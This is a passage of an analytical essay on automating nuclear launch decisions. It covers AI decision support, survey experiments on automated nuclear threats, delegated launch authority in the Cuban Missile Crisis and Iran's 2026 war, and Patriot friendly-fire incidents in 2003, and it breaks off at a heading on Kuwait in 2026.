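Supporters of decision support can accept most of this evidence, since they want AI only for the work before a launch decision. In an Air Force experiment, the best of several AI tools drew up battle plans faster and with fewer errors than military professionals, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that AI, when it works well, takes over technical detail and leaves people more time for strategic choices.

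Software could also expose mistaken assumptions. On the *Vincennes*, a simple program could have warned the captain that the aircraft he believed to be diving at him was climbing. A language model could list reasons a warning might be false, which a junior officer might hesitate to do in front of a general. These uses make disagreement easier, whereas a single ranked list of options tends to make it harder.

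Whether faster software would give leaders more time to decide depends on how a military uses the minutes saved. In the war with Iran, American forces used a faster targeting process to attack thousands of targets in a short period, so at least part of the gain went into more strikes. Software is more likely to give leaders time after a missile warning, because the time of impact sets the deadline. If it cut a six-minute assessment to two minutes, the president could have four more minutes to decide, provided that nobody moved the decision earlier.

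To test both sides' claims, researchers could give the same simulated warnings to officers working alone, officers working with AI, and the AI by itself. They would count how often each group acted on a false warning and how often it dismissed a real attack. They would also record how much time the decision-maker had left when the briefing arrived, and whether they used that time to check anything. Critics would expect officers with AI to accept more false warnings than officers without it, while supporters would expect them to accept fewer and have more time left. Researchers could then compare the officers using AI with the AI alone to see whether the officers' corrections did more good than harm.

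In some test cases, the AI should fail to report a real attack, because people can also err by doing nothing when it gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues could not measure that error in their experiment. The AI's mistakes should also be about as rare as in real service, so the test needs many participants. If the system errs once in 100 warnings, 400 officers who judge 50 warnings each will see only 200 errors in total. If they miss 8% of those, researchers will have 16 failures to study.

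Militaries could collect more cases from exercises and daily use. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units record both flaws in AI systems and mistakes by their users, much as they already report accidents. For a fair comparison, the records would have to include the times an officer overruled the system and was wrong.

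## Whether giving up control makes a threat more effective

A government that removes people from the launch decision loses whatever chance they had of catching a machine's mistake. Supporters of an automatic trigger think it makes the threat more believable, because an enemy who doubts that a leader would start a nuclear war may still believe that a machine would. In the words of the political scientist Dan Reiter, "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) quote him in *Delegating Destruction* and report three experiments on whether people find an automated nuclear threat more convincing. They argue that a state which pre-delegates launch authority or raises its alert level still leaves the final choice to a human, who may refuse.

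### A Russian invasion of Estonia

All three experiments used the same imaginary crisis, set in 2030. The war in Ukraine is over, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces invade Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin warns NATO not to attack his troops with missiles or strike aircraft.

An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), describes three forms of this warning. In the ambiguous form, Putin adds only that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack. In the explicit form, he threatens to respond immediately with at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries. The automated form is the same, except that Russian AI will launch the weapon by itself if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents who read either nuclear threat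 also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, for the automated threat, that the system was on.

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public. All of them read the ambiguous warning, and then about half read each nuclear threat. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 people and used milder wording. It left out the first study's statement that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. The third, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of Parliament, who read all the versions.

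Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, which measured whether they believed the threat. They also rated their support for crossing it, which measured whether the threat worked.

### What the public and Parliament answered

An explicit nuclear threat had more effect than the ambiguous warning, whether or not it was automated. In the first study, the share of respondents who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% to 56%, and support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. The next table isolates the effect of automation by comparing the automated threat with the same threat under Putin's control.

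| | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear change |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No clear change | Down about 9 points |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No clear change |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human-controlled one. Under each threat, 42% to 47% still supported crossing it. In the second study, automation again made the threat more believable. Support for crossing the line moved in the expected direction, but by too little to rule out chance, so the results of the two public studies may not conflict.

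Members of Parliament showed the opposite pattern. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the ambiguous warning, 38.5% after the human-controlled threat and 39.1% after the automated one, so automation barely raised their estimate. Yet it made them less likely to support crossing the line by about nine percentage points, or about ten people in a sample of 117.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The members may have been less sure of their estimate because nobody can bargain with a machine, and may have backed down to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to cite when explaining a retreat to voters. The study did not test either explanation. If the second is right, the trigger worked by giving these politicians an excuse, which would not show that an enemy will believe an automated threat. Even in the first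 public study, greater belief in the threat accounted for only just over a quarter of automation's effect on support for crossing the line.

The members also saw little difference in the risk of an accident. They put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, without NATO crossing the line, at 26.3% under human control and 28.2% with automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may trust military testing more than the public does. Fear of accidents might discourage a threatening state's leaders from building a trigger, but it might also frighten the other side into giving way.

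Threatening nuclear use also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the ambiguous warning, the explicit threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous. They also made the public more willing to raise defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not clearly increase these effects, perhaps because opinions of Russia were already so low. The researchers did not ask the members of Parliament these questions.

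### Proving that the trigger is on

The members' estimate of 39% is odd if they took the scenario literally. They had read that the machine would launch automatically and that their own intelligence services had confirmed it was on, so nuclear use should have been close to certain once NATO aircraft appeared. They must have doubted the report, expected the system to fail, or assumed Putin could still stop it. A real government making this threat would find it harder to convince them, because it could not control what their intelligence services reported.

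The obvious way to prove that an automatic trigger exists is to show the enemy the program, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think states are very unlikely to share the source code because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A state could stage a test, but this would show only that the machine can launch, not that it is currently switched on. A leader could announce the trigger publicly, at the risk of looking foolish if the claim proved false. Spies or intercepted messages might confirm the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz expect it to be most believable from a government that is losing a war or an autocrat who is known to distrust the army.

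They also point out that a state has a reason to bluff, because a fake trigger can frighten the enemy without the risk of a misfire. But they think partial belief may be enough, and a calculation with invented numbers supports this. Suppose NATO sees a 40% chance that Putin would carry out a nuclear threat himself and a 95% chance that a working trigger would. If NATO thinks there is a 20% chance that the trigger is on, it would put the overall chance of nuclear use at 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40%, or 51%. That is 11 points higher than without the trigger, close to the rise in the first study. On the same assumptions, the rise of about half a point among members of Parliament would mean they saw only a 1% chance that the trigger was on.

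An override makes the threat of automatic launch less credible. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that leaders want to keep control over any nuclear use, and a leader who feared a misfire would want a way to stop the machine. An enemy that knows about the override can attack and expect the leader to stop the launch. The threat would still be somewhat stronger than an ordinary one, because the launch would go ahead unless the leader stopped it. No test can rule out a secret override, and an enemy should suspect that one exists because it would seem to let the leader stop a mistaken launch while keeping the threat frightening.

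In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (2023), Steven Sacks, a captain in the US Marine Corps Reserve, considers a similar problem with conventional weapons. He imagines a naval blockade in which the defender has switched uncrewed vessels to autonomous mode, so that they will fire at any foreign ship that comes too close.

| | The attacker has understood the threat | The attacker has not understood it |
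|---|---|---|
| The weapons work predictably | A tripwire: both sides know what will happen | The attacker has to guess |
| The weapons do not work predictably | A bluff: the attacker believes in a tripwire that may fail | Neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks considers the working tripwire the most stable case. But a working tripwire and a successful bluff look the same to an attacker. The defender could remove much of the doubt by letting the attacker watch the vessels sink a few target ships. A nuclear power cannot demonstrate its whole threat this way.

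Perimeter did not test this, because Soviet leaders kept it secret, and Horowitz notes that experts still disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed. Medvedev's allusion to the "Dead Hand" in 2025 was closer to a public threat, but it won no concession. Trump said he was moving submarines in case the statements were "more than just that", according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). The Kremlin then played the episode down, as Shelton (2025) reports in *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*. Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, thought the American response was useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion. But the episode was a poor test of an automated threat, because Medvedev did not lead Russia and had not claimed that the system was switched on, and Trump did not specify which of Medvedev's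 words had prompted the order, according to The Moscow Times' *Trump deploys nuclear submarines in row with Russia* (2025).

### Two opposed triggers

Strategists often compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. The New Statesman observes that the game's logic encourages players to make it more dangerous. Throwing out the wheel also works only if the other driver sees it in time and can still steer. Herman Kahn made the general point in 1965, in a passage reprinted by the Hudson Institute, that either side can usually win by increasing its efforts, "provided the other side did not negate the increase" by doing the same.

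Whether two triggers would conflict depends on what sets them off. Suppose Russia and NATO each had a trigger that fired only after a nuclear explosion on its own territory. Both could stay on indefinitely, and neither would fire unless somebody attacked or a sensor failed. Now suppose that Russia's trigger launches a nuclear weapon if NATO aircraft attack its troops in Estonia, and that NATO has programmed its aircraft to attack those troops if they are still there on Friday. If the troops stay and both systems work as announced, nuclear war starts on Friday. One government has to switch its system off, and each will wait for the other to do it. A trigger that protects a conquest is therefore much more likely to conflict with another trigger than one that responds only to a nuclear attack.

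Even triggers with compatible conditions would remove a chance to stop after a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trigger has a 1% chance of misfiring during a crisis. If only one side has a trigger, the other side's leaders can still telephone after a single mistaken explosion before deciding whether to retaliate. If they hold back half the time, the chance of a nuclear exchange is 0.5%. If both sides have triggers, the chance that at least one misfires is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, and the other then fires automatically, so an exchange is about four times as likely.

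People might limit that risk by signalling to each other that they want to stop. Sacks cites war games in which autonomous systems understood such signals less well than humans did. Designers often program these systems to decide quickly and exploit openings, so he expects them to escalate where a person would hesitate. A government that saw its opponent preparing a trigger would also have a reason to activate its own first, because only the first to commit gains anything. That would leave less time for talks while both governments could still change their minds.

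### Protecting a country and protecting a conquest

The experiments tested a threat made by an invader, while the usual argument for a trigger is that it prevents a nuclear attack on the country that owns it. Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which is persuading an enemy not to act, from compellence, which is making it change course, and generally find compellence harder. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that their scenario is partly each, because Putin wants both to prevent a NATO attack and to make the alliance abandon a long-standing promise.

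Threats in support of a conquest are hard to believe because carrying them out would invite nuclear retaliation when the threatening state's survival is not at stake. Sceptics of nuclear blackmail point to the Kargil war of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India did not. A machine could help most with this kind of threat, because the enemy's main doubt is whether a human would carry it out.

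A country that wants to deter a nuclear attack on itself has less to gain from giving up control. Its enemies have good reason to expect retaliation if its weapons and command system survive, and Horowitz argues that states confident they can retaliate are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. If an enemy doubts that the weapons and command system would survive, announcing an automatic trigger helps only if the enemy believes that the trigger and its missiles would. The political scientist Rose McDermott (2026) raises the possibility of a leader who, "out of arrogance or narcissism", does not believe the other side could retaliate. An automatic trigger would probably not deter such a leader any better than a human commander would.

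The experiments therefore give only indirect support to Lowther and McGiffin, who want an American trigger to deter a decapitating strike. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might also strengthen that kind of deterrence, but they leave that question to future research. Their own result is more useful to an aggressor. The trigger in their scenario would also be more prone to error than one that waits for nuclear explosions, since it would have to distinguish a NATO attack from an exercise or a routine patrol. An opponent could try to stay just below its threshold, for instance by sending ground troops without air strikes. But in the first public study, explicit nuclear threats of both kinds also reduced support for military action that did not literally violate Putin's warning.

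Kahn doubted that every government could use such threats. He wrote in 1962 that trying to get one's way "by looking insane and dauntless" might be an option for a totalitarian state but not for a democracy in a democratic alliance. For NATO to make such a threat, its members would also have to accept that a machine could start a nuclear war in their name.

Schwartz and Horowitz present their finding as a warning, writing that it "does not at all suggest that states should adopt these systems". In their August 2026 article, they call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries against adopting such systems. They want the alliance to prepare for an automated threat through war games and to punish states that build these systems, for example with sanctions. They also recommend making nuclear forces more likely to survive a first strike. This would weaken the defensive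 reasons for building a trigger, but it would do less to discourage a government that wanted one to protect a conquest.

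## How delegated authority has behaved in crises and wars

The experiments on automated threats used an imaginary crisis, but evidence about delegated authority comes from real crises and wars. Supporters of delegation expect commanders to stay within their instructions, while critics expect mistakes, lost contact and unintended escalation. As far as anyone knows, no commander since 1945 has used a nuclear weapon on delegated authority. The best evidence comes from Cuba in 1962, where Soviet officers might have needed such authority within days, and from Iran in 2026, where units apparently fired conventional missiles on advance instructions.

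### General Pliyev's battlefield weapons

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. The best known could reach American cities, but General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander on the island, also had 98 short-range nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 80 warheads for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft. It believes that crews needed codes from Moscow to fire the long-range missiles but not the short-range ones. Kramer (1995), however, writes in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that no nuclear weapon in Cuba had a technical lock. But the warheads were stored separately, and Pliyev would have needed the cooperation of troops all along the chain of command to use them without permission.

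Whether he had permission depends on a series of orders, drafts and conversations.

| Date in 1962 | What happened | Did Pliyev receive authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Before departure | Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky briefed the commanders | Yes, according to General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the operation |
| 8 September | The Defence Ministry drafted permission to use the short-range weapons if the United States attacked and Moscow was out of reach | No, because Malinovsky never signed it |
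| 8 September | Malinovsky signed a general order for defending the island | Not explicitly |
| 22 October | Malinovsky ordered higher combat readiness but excluded all nuclear warheads | No |
| 26 October | Pliyev asked for authority to prepare short-range missiles for launch if American troops invaded | No, Moscow refused |
| 27 October | Malinovsky prohibited any nuclear use without orders from Moscow | No |

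Gribkov revealed the short-range weapons at a conference in Havana in 1992, shocking Robert McNamara and other former American officials. He said the unsigned draft recorded what Malinovsky had told the commanders in person, and other Soviet veterans also said they had received such instructions orally.

Historians have not settled whether Pliyev had authority to order nuclear use. Kramer writes that he had none at any time during the crisis. Radchenko (2025) concludes in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Pliyev "probably" had none, and adds that even a commander with authority might not have fired. According to the Archive, Khrushchev had probably not approved the draft, but Soviet troops would in all likelihood have used the weapons against an American landing.

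*Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (1962), a signed order, reserves the decision to go into combat for the Soviet government. It requires a signal from Moscow before the use of the long-range missiles or the cruise missiles meant for the American base at Guantanamo. But it assigns the Luna rockets to infantry regiments without specifying who could order them to fire nuclear warheads, which leaves open whether local commanders could do so without Moscow's approval.

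Pliyev's request of 26 October counts against Gribkov's account, since a commander who thought he had authority would not need to ask for it. However, Malinovsky had excluded the warheads four days earlier, so Pliyev may have been trying to regain a permission he had lost. The ban of 27 October is also ambiguous. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (Malinovsky, 1962), where Pavlov is Pliyev's code name, Malinovsky "categorically" confirmed the prohibition. "Confirm" implies that the ban was not new, but Malinovsky probably would not have repeated it if he had been sure Pliyev understood it. Kramer dates the categorical bans to 22 and 25 October, but he wrote before the telegrams became public, and the 25 October telegram concerns warheads still aboard a ship.

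The Soviet leaders had themselves wavered over whether to allow the use of nuclear weapons. Notes in the National Security Archive's collection from the night of 22 October record a proposal to use the short-range weapons if American troops landed from the air, but to hold back the long-range missiles. Malinovsky advised waiting until one in the morning, apparently to avoid giving the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons. The order he sent Pliyev that night excluded all nuclear warheads from the weapons Pliyev could use.

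Moscow's ban held, but it was never tested under the conditions for which the ministry had drafted the permission, because the line to Cuba kept working and no American troops landed. If Malinovsky had signed the draft and an attack had then cut the line, Pliyev's authority would have taken effect just as Moscow lost the means to cancel it.

Soviet troops opened fire once during the crisis, shooting down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba on 27 October. Kramer writes that their rules allowed them to fire only at aircraft carrying out an attack, and Malinovsky told Pliyev the next day that he had been too hasty. But under the September order, the air-defence forces were to keep foreign aircraft out of Cuban airspace, and Pliyev was to decide whether to use them in combat. Unless later orders had clearly narrowed these instructions, the officers who fired could have believed they were following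 orders.

Kramer argues that the crisis made Soviet leaders more determined to control every nuclear weapon from Moscow. In the following years they stationed warheads in Eastern Europe under agreements that gave their allies no say in using them. They also saw a need for technical locks on the weapons.

### Submarine B-59

The ban of 27 October listed missiles, Lunas and aircraft but not torpedoes. Four Soviet diesel submarines had sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. Their captains had only oral instructions for using it, according to the National Security Archive. HistoryNet reports, in an interview about the book *Khrushchev's Cold War*, that the captains were to defend their submarines but that the instructions were ambiguous about how. A submerged captain could not reliably hear from Moscow, so he had to interpret the instructions himself.

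On 27 October, American ships and aircraft tracked down B-59, one of the four submarines. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, surfaced without firing the torpedo, though witnesses disagree about how close he came to firing it.

Vadim Orlov, a signals officer aboard the submarine, remembered the crisis as happening under water. In his recollection, published by the National Security Archive, Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted that war might already have started above them. Savitsky then controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and the submarine group's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov. Popular accounts credit Arkhipov with saving the world.

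Arkhipov himself said the greatest danger came after the submarine had surfaced. His account, also in the National Security Archive's collection, describes aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, firing their cannon and shining searchlights. The light blinded the men on the bridge, and Savitsky was briefly unable to give orders. Arkhipov said that the captain could have dived by instinct, and that once they were underwater nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or around it. According to the National Security Archive, he played down his own role and how close Savitsky came to launching.

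Orlov, two other crew members and Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, have said that Savitsky did order a dive and call for the torpedo. None of the four witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. In the most dramatic version, three officers voted and Arkhipov alone refused. Arms Control Wonk (2010) retold this version with a warning about the reliability of oral history. Orlov recalled a consultation but no vote. Radchenko calls the evidence contradictory and agrees with another historian that the chance of nuclear war starting this way was "exceedingly small".

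In every account, Savitsky could have fired the torpedo without disobeying anyone. His instructions were to defend the submarine, and a captain who believed that aircraft were attacking him could have thought the torpedo was the proper way to do it. Whichever account is right, the presence of other officers and a few minutes to calm down probably restrained him.

### Iran's dispersed missile command

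On 28 February 2026, the first day of a war, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officers. Iran had prepared for such an attack. In 2008 the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, had divided itself into 31 provincial commands. Each could fight without orders from Tehran, according to Hilotin (2026), in *Iran’s chain-of-command in chaos*. Gulf News' *Mosaic defence doctrine* describes how the Guards spread commanders, weapons and units over many places. It reports that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, cited the doctrine when he argued that Iran's ability to fight did not depend on any one leader or command centre.

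Iranian forces began firing almost at once, and some of their targets embarrassed the government. On 1 March Al Jazeera asked Araghchi about attacks on Gulf Arab countries, including Oman, which had mediated Iran's nuclear talks with the United States. He said that what happened in Oman "was not our choice". Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes him saying that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. He added that the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets.

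Few governments have described their own pre-delegation so openly during a war. But Araghchi had a motive to blame isolated units, because Iran still needed Oman as a mediator. President Masoud Pezeshkian later gave a similar explanation for the strikes on Gulf states. The Middle East Forum, a hawkish American think tank, disputes this explanation. Its *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* cites reports that Iran fired 137 missiles and 209 drones towards the United Arab Emirates on the first day, and argues that disorganised units could not have launched such a large, coordinated attack.

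That argument rules out improvisation but not pre-delegation, because many commands starting the same prepared plan when bombs begin to fall would also produce a large, orderly salvo. The speed and size of the attack suggest that somebody had chosen the Emirates as a target in advance, which makes the attack harder for Iran's leaders to disown.

On 7 March Pezeshkian announced that the interim leadership council governing in place of the dead leader had asked the forces to refrain from attacks. *It’s not clear who is really in control in Iran* (2026), an editorial in the Emirati newspaper The National, says the war seemed to ease only for a moment and notes that Pezeshkian has no authority over military matters. Some units may not have received the request or may have ignored it, or the commanders they did obey may have wanted to continue.

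Events in April fit this last possibility. On 17 April Araghchi declared the Strait of Hormuz "completely open" to commercial ships. The next day the Guards' navy attacked several ships and announced that no vessel could pass. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, April 18, 2026* (2026) judged that the Guards' commander, Ahmad Vahidi, and his inner circle had probably taken control of both the military response and the negotiating position, at least for a time. Hilotin writes that reports of Iranian strikes in Oman emerged in July, within a day of Araghchi's talks there. A ship's captain or an Omani official would struggle to tell whether a central command was overruling its diplomats or nobody controlled the units.

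Iran later fired missiles at Israel on 7 and 8 June, after an Israeli strike on Beirut. The Jerusalem Post's *Khamenei communication lines disrupted since Iran attacks, report says* relays an account of the launches from Iran International, an opposition outlet based in London, which relied on one anonymous source. The source thought the launches had probably followed "pre-established military protocols", because they came too quickly for Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, to have exchanged messages with his commanders. Speed is weak evidence of standing instructions, because Vahidi or another senior officer could have ordered a quick response without consulting Khamenei.

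Khamenei, the dead leader's son, rebuilt the top of the command over the summer. In August he made six military appointments in 48 hours, as Sharifi reports in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*. He also formally confirmed Vahidi as the Guards' commander, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran*. On 31 October his office announced that he had met the country's three top commanders, the first publicly disclosed meeting with all of them since the war began. These steps restored a recognisable chain of command, but the provincial commands may still have the freedom they had in March.

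### What delegation preserved and who could stop it

| | Pliyev's short-range weapons | B-59's torpedo | Iran's missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did delegation preserve the ability to respond? | No attack tested it | The captain could physically fire without Moscow | Firing continued after the leaders died |
| Did units exceed their instructions? | Not with nuclear weapons | The instructions were too vague to tell | In Oman, Araghchi suggested that they hit targets the government had not chosen |
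| Could leaders stop them? | Yes, while the line worked | Moscow could not; officers aboard could | Briefly at most, and some leaders may not have wanted to |
| Could the enemy tell a decision from a standing order? | The Americans did not know the weapons were there | The Americans did not know about the torpedo | Not reliably |

Supporters of pre-delegated authority have their best evidence in Iran, which kept firing missiles after its supreme leader was killed. But delegation was not the only reason. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 16, 2026* (2026) found that veteran Guards commanders still held the top positions after the strikes, so some central direction may have survived. Units given launch authority in advance may also fail to use it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026* (2026) relays an Israeli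 military claim that soldiers in some missile units refused to go to launch sites because they feared air strikes. Israel had an interest in making Iran's forces look demoralised, but the fear is plausible after weeks of bombing.

Problems came more often from instructions broad enough to allow an act the leaders did not want than from the rogue officer critics often imagine. Neither Cuba nor Iran supplies a clear example of such an officer. If Iranian units really had only general instructions, the crews who fired at Oman may have complied with them fully. Eisenhower's advisers had found similar gaps in his instructions before anyone used them, but tighter wording would not have helped a captain who misread the situation.

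To stop units from acting on delegated authority, a leader needs working communications with them, and the units must accept the leader's right to give them orders. Malinovsky had both, but Iran's interim council may have had neither in March 2026, because the war had damaged communications and the man who announced the council's request did not command the forces. A decapitating attack tends to remove both, so delegated authority is hardest to withdraw in the situation for which leaders grant it.

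The attacked country also has trouble working out whom to hold responsible. A government can disown a strike by blaming an isolated unit, as Araghchi did, and its neighbours cannot easily check. The doctrine Iran announced in the autumn could make this harder. Ravid (2026), in *Iran's supreme leader orders "maximum" response to any U.S. attack*, quotes Khamenei's instruction to meet a renewed attack with an immediate response "without geographical limitations". Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV (2026), describes this in *‘No geographical limits’* as a shift from measured, delayed retaliation to unannounced retaliation. Publicity may help the threat to deter. But if Iran fired missiles, Washington would not know whether Khamenei had decided to launch them that day or commanders were carrying out an order from October. It therefore would not know whether negotiating with him could stop the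 next salvo.

The evidence from Iran applies only partly to nuclear weapons. Nuclear forces would also need a working communications line and a recognised leader, because that need does not depend on what the missile carries. But how often Iranian units fired, or hit the wrong country, does not show how often nuclear units would, because the Iranian crews were already at war and using weapons that their side was launching by the hundred. A nuclear commander would have fewer weapons, more safeguards and a much stronger reason to hesitate, as Pliyev's caution in asking permission suggests. Such a commander might therefore misuse delegated authority less often than a conventional missile unit would, but might also fail to use it after a real attack.

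The consequences of a single error differ even more. After Iran struck Oman, Iran's president apologised to the Gulf states, and in July its foreign minister was again holding talks in Muscat, although reports of new strikes followed. If one of Pliyev's Lunas had destroyed an American landing force, Khrushchev could have apologised just as sincerely, but Kennedy would have had to decide whether to believe him with thousands of Americans dead and more nuclear weapons still in Cuba.

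## What has happened when allied forces misread each other

Allied forces shot down friendly aircraft during the wars in Iraq and Iran. In the case with the fullest public record, most of the problems came from missing or failed links, though critics of linked command systems fear that one ally's mistake will spread to the others.

### A Tornado on its way home

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry into the causes.

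The battery was mainly there to protect ground troops from missiles. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Patriot's computer identified these missiles by flight path and other features, using criteria that covered the many types in the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent towards its base, and the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

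One of the criteria was the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe, or IFF, a radio exchange in which a ground station sends a coded question and a friendly aircraft automatically answers. The Tornado did not answer. The board concluded that its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the encrypted version, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF signal during the flight. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but the airmen could use them only if they knew it had failed.

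Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory cause and thought the battery's poor connections might have made them harder to get. If the power failure disabled the whole IFF set, however, loading the codes would not have saved this aircraft.

The battery's connections were poor because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The board thought that with a better picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

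The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Register (2004) relayed a description of them as "inexperienced US troops", but the Ministry of Defence calls them fully trained. The problem was their training, which taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had them practise against generic threats rather than false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, and the crew broke no rule by firing.

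| Cause | Kind of problem |
|---|---|
| Missile criteria too broad | Settings inside one system |
| Self-defence rules too loose | Rules, not links |
| Tornado's IFF silent | A link that failed without warning |
| Mode 1 codes not loaded | Missing information |
| No direct line to headquarters | A missing link |
| Return route planned without regard to Patriot positions | Poor coordination between air and ground planners |
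| Training to fire early and trust the computer | Training, not links |

No case in the table involves one ally's false data spreading to another. The closest example of too much connection is the coalition's dependence on IFF. When friendly aircraft normally answer, silence can look like evidence of an enemy, even though a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter is also silent. Perimeter has the same weakness, because a communications failure could look like the result of an attack.

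As the British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament, no single cause was to blame. However, the Ministry of Defence summary concludes that a working IFF reply in Mode 4 would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot. The officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended two measures that would reveal a failed IFF. Every aircraft should confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning should respond to every type of failure.

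### The Navy jet

On 2 April 2003 two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The crew that mistakenly fired on the aircraft was also American but belonged to a different service.

According to the public summary of the Defense Science Board's inquiry, Patriot classified one of the two coalition aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The summary does not name the aircraft, but Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* connects the summary to White's death. Since the Tornado was the aircraft classified as an anti-radiation missile, White's jet must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile.

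In *Army of None*, Scharre gives an account in which a communications link played a more direct part. The radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because of interference from other radars. Headquarters told the battery to ready its launchers, intending this only as preparation. But the battery's system was set to fire automatically, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, a better radio would not have prevented the mistake, because the order arrived intact and headquarters did not know how the battery's system would respond to it.

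The two cases also differ in the part people played. The Tornado's crew died after soldiers looked at a screen and decided to launch, whereas White died, in Scharre's account, after a machine launched without an explicit order. Having a human in the loop was not enough to protect the Tornado because the soldiers had only the computer's classification to go on.

The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls behind these losses and a third incident, in which the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Aegis ships did not routinely exchange and match their tracks, although people tended to assume they did, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third shortfall was that Patriot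 operated in a largely automatic way suited to a heavy missile attack, but no such attack came.

Patriot instead faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. It engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, which was about one for every 20,000 flights but nearly a fifth of these eleven engagements. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen eventually. It recommended safe return corridors, a repaired IFF system and more control for operators.

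Giving the operators more control would have helped the Tornado's crew only if the operators had also had better information. A more independent operator who saw the same symbol on the screen, received no reply and had the same minute to decide might well have fired too.

### Kuwait in 2026

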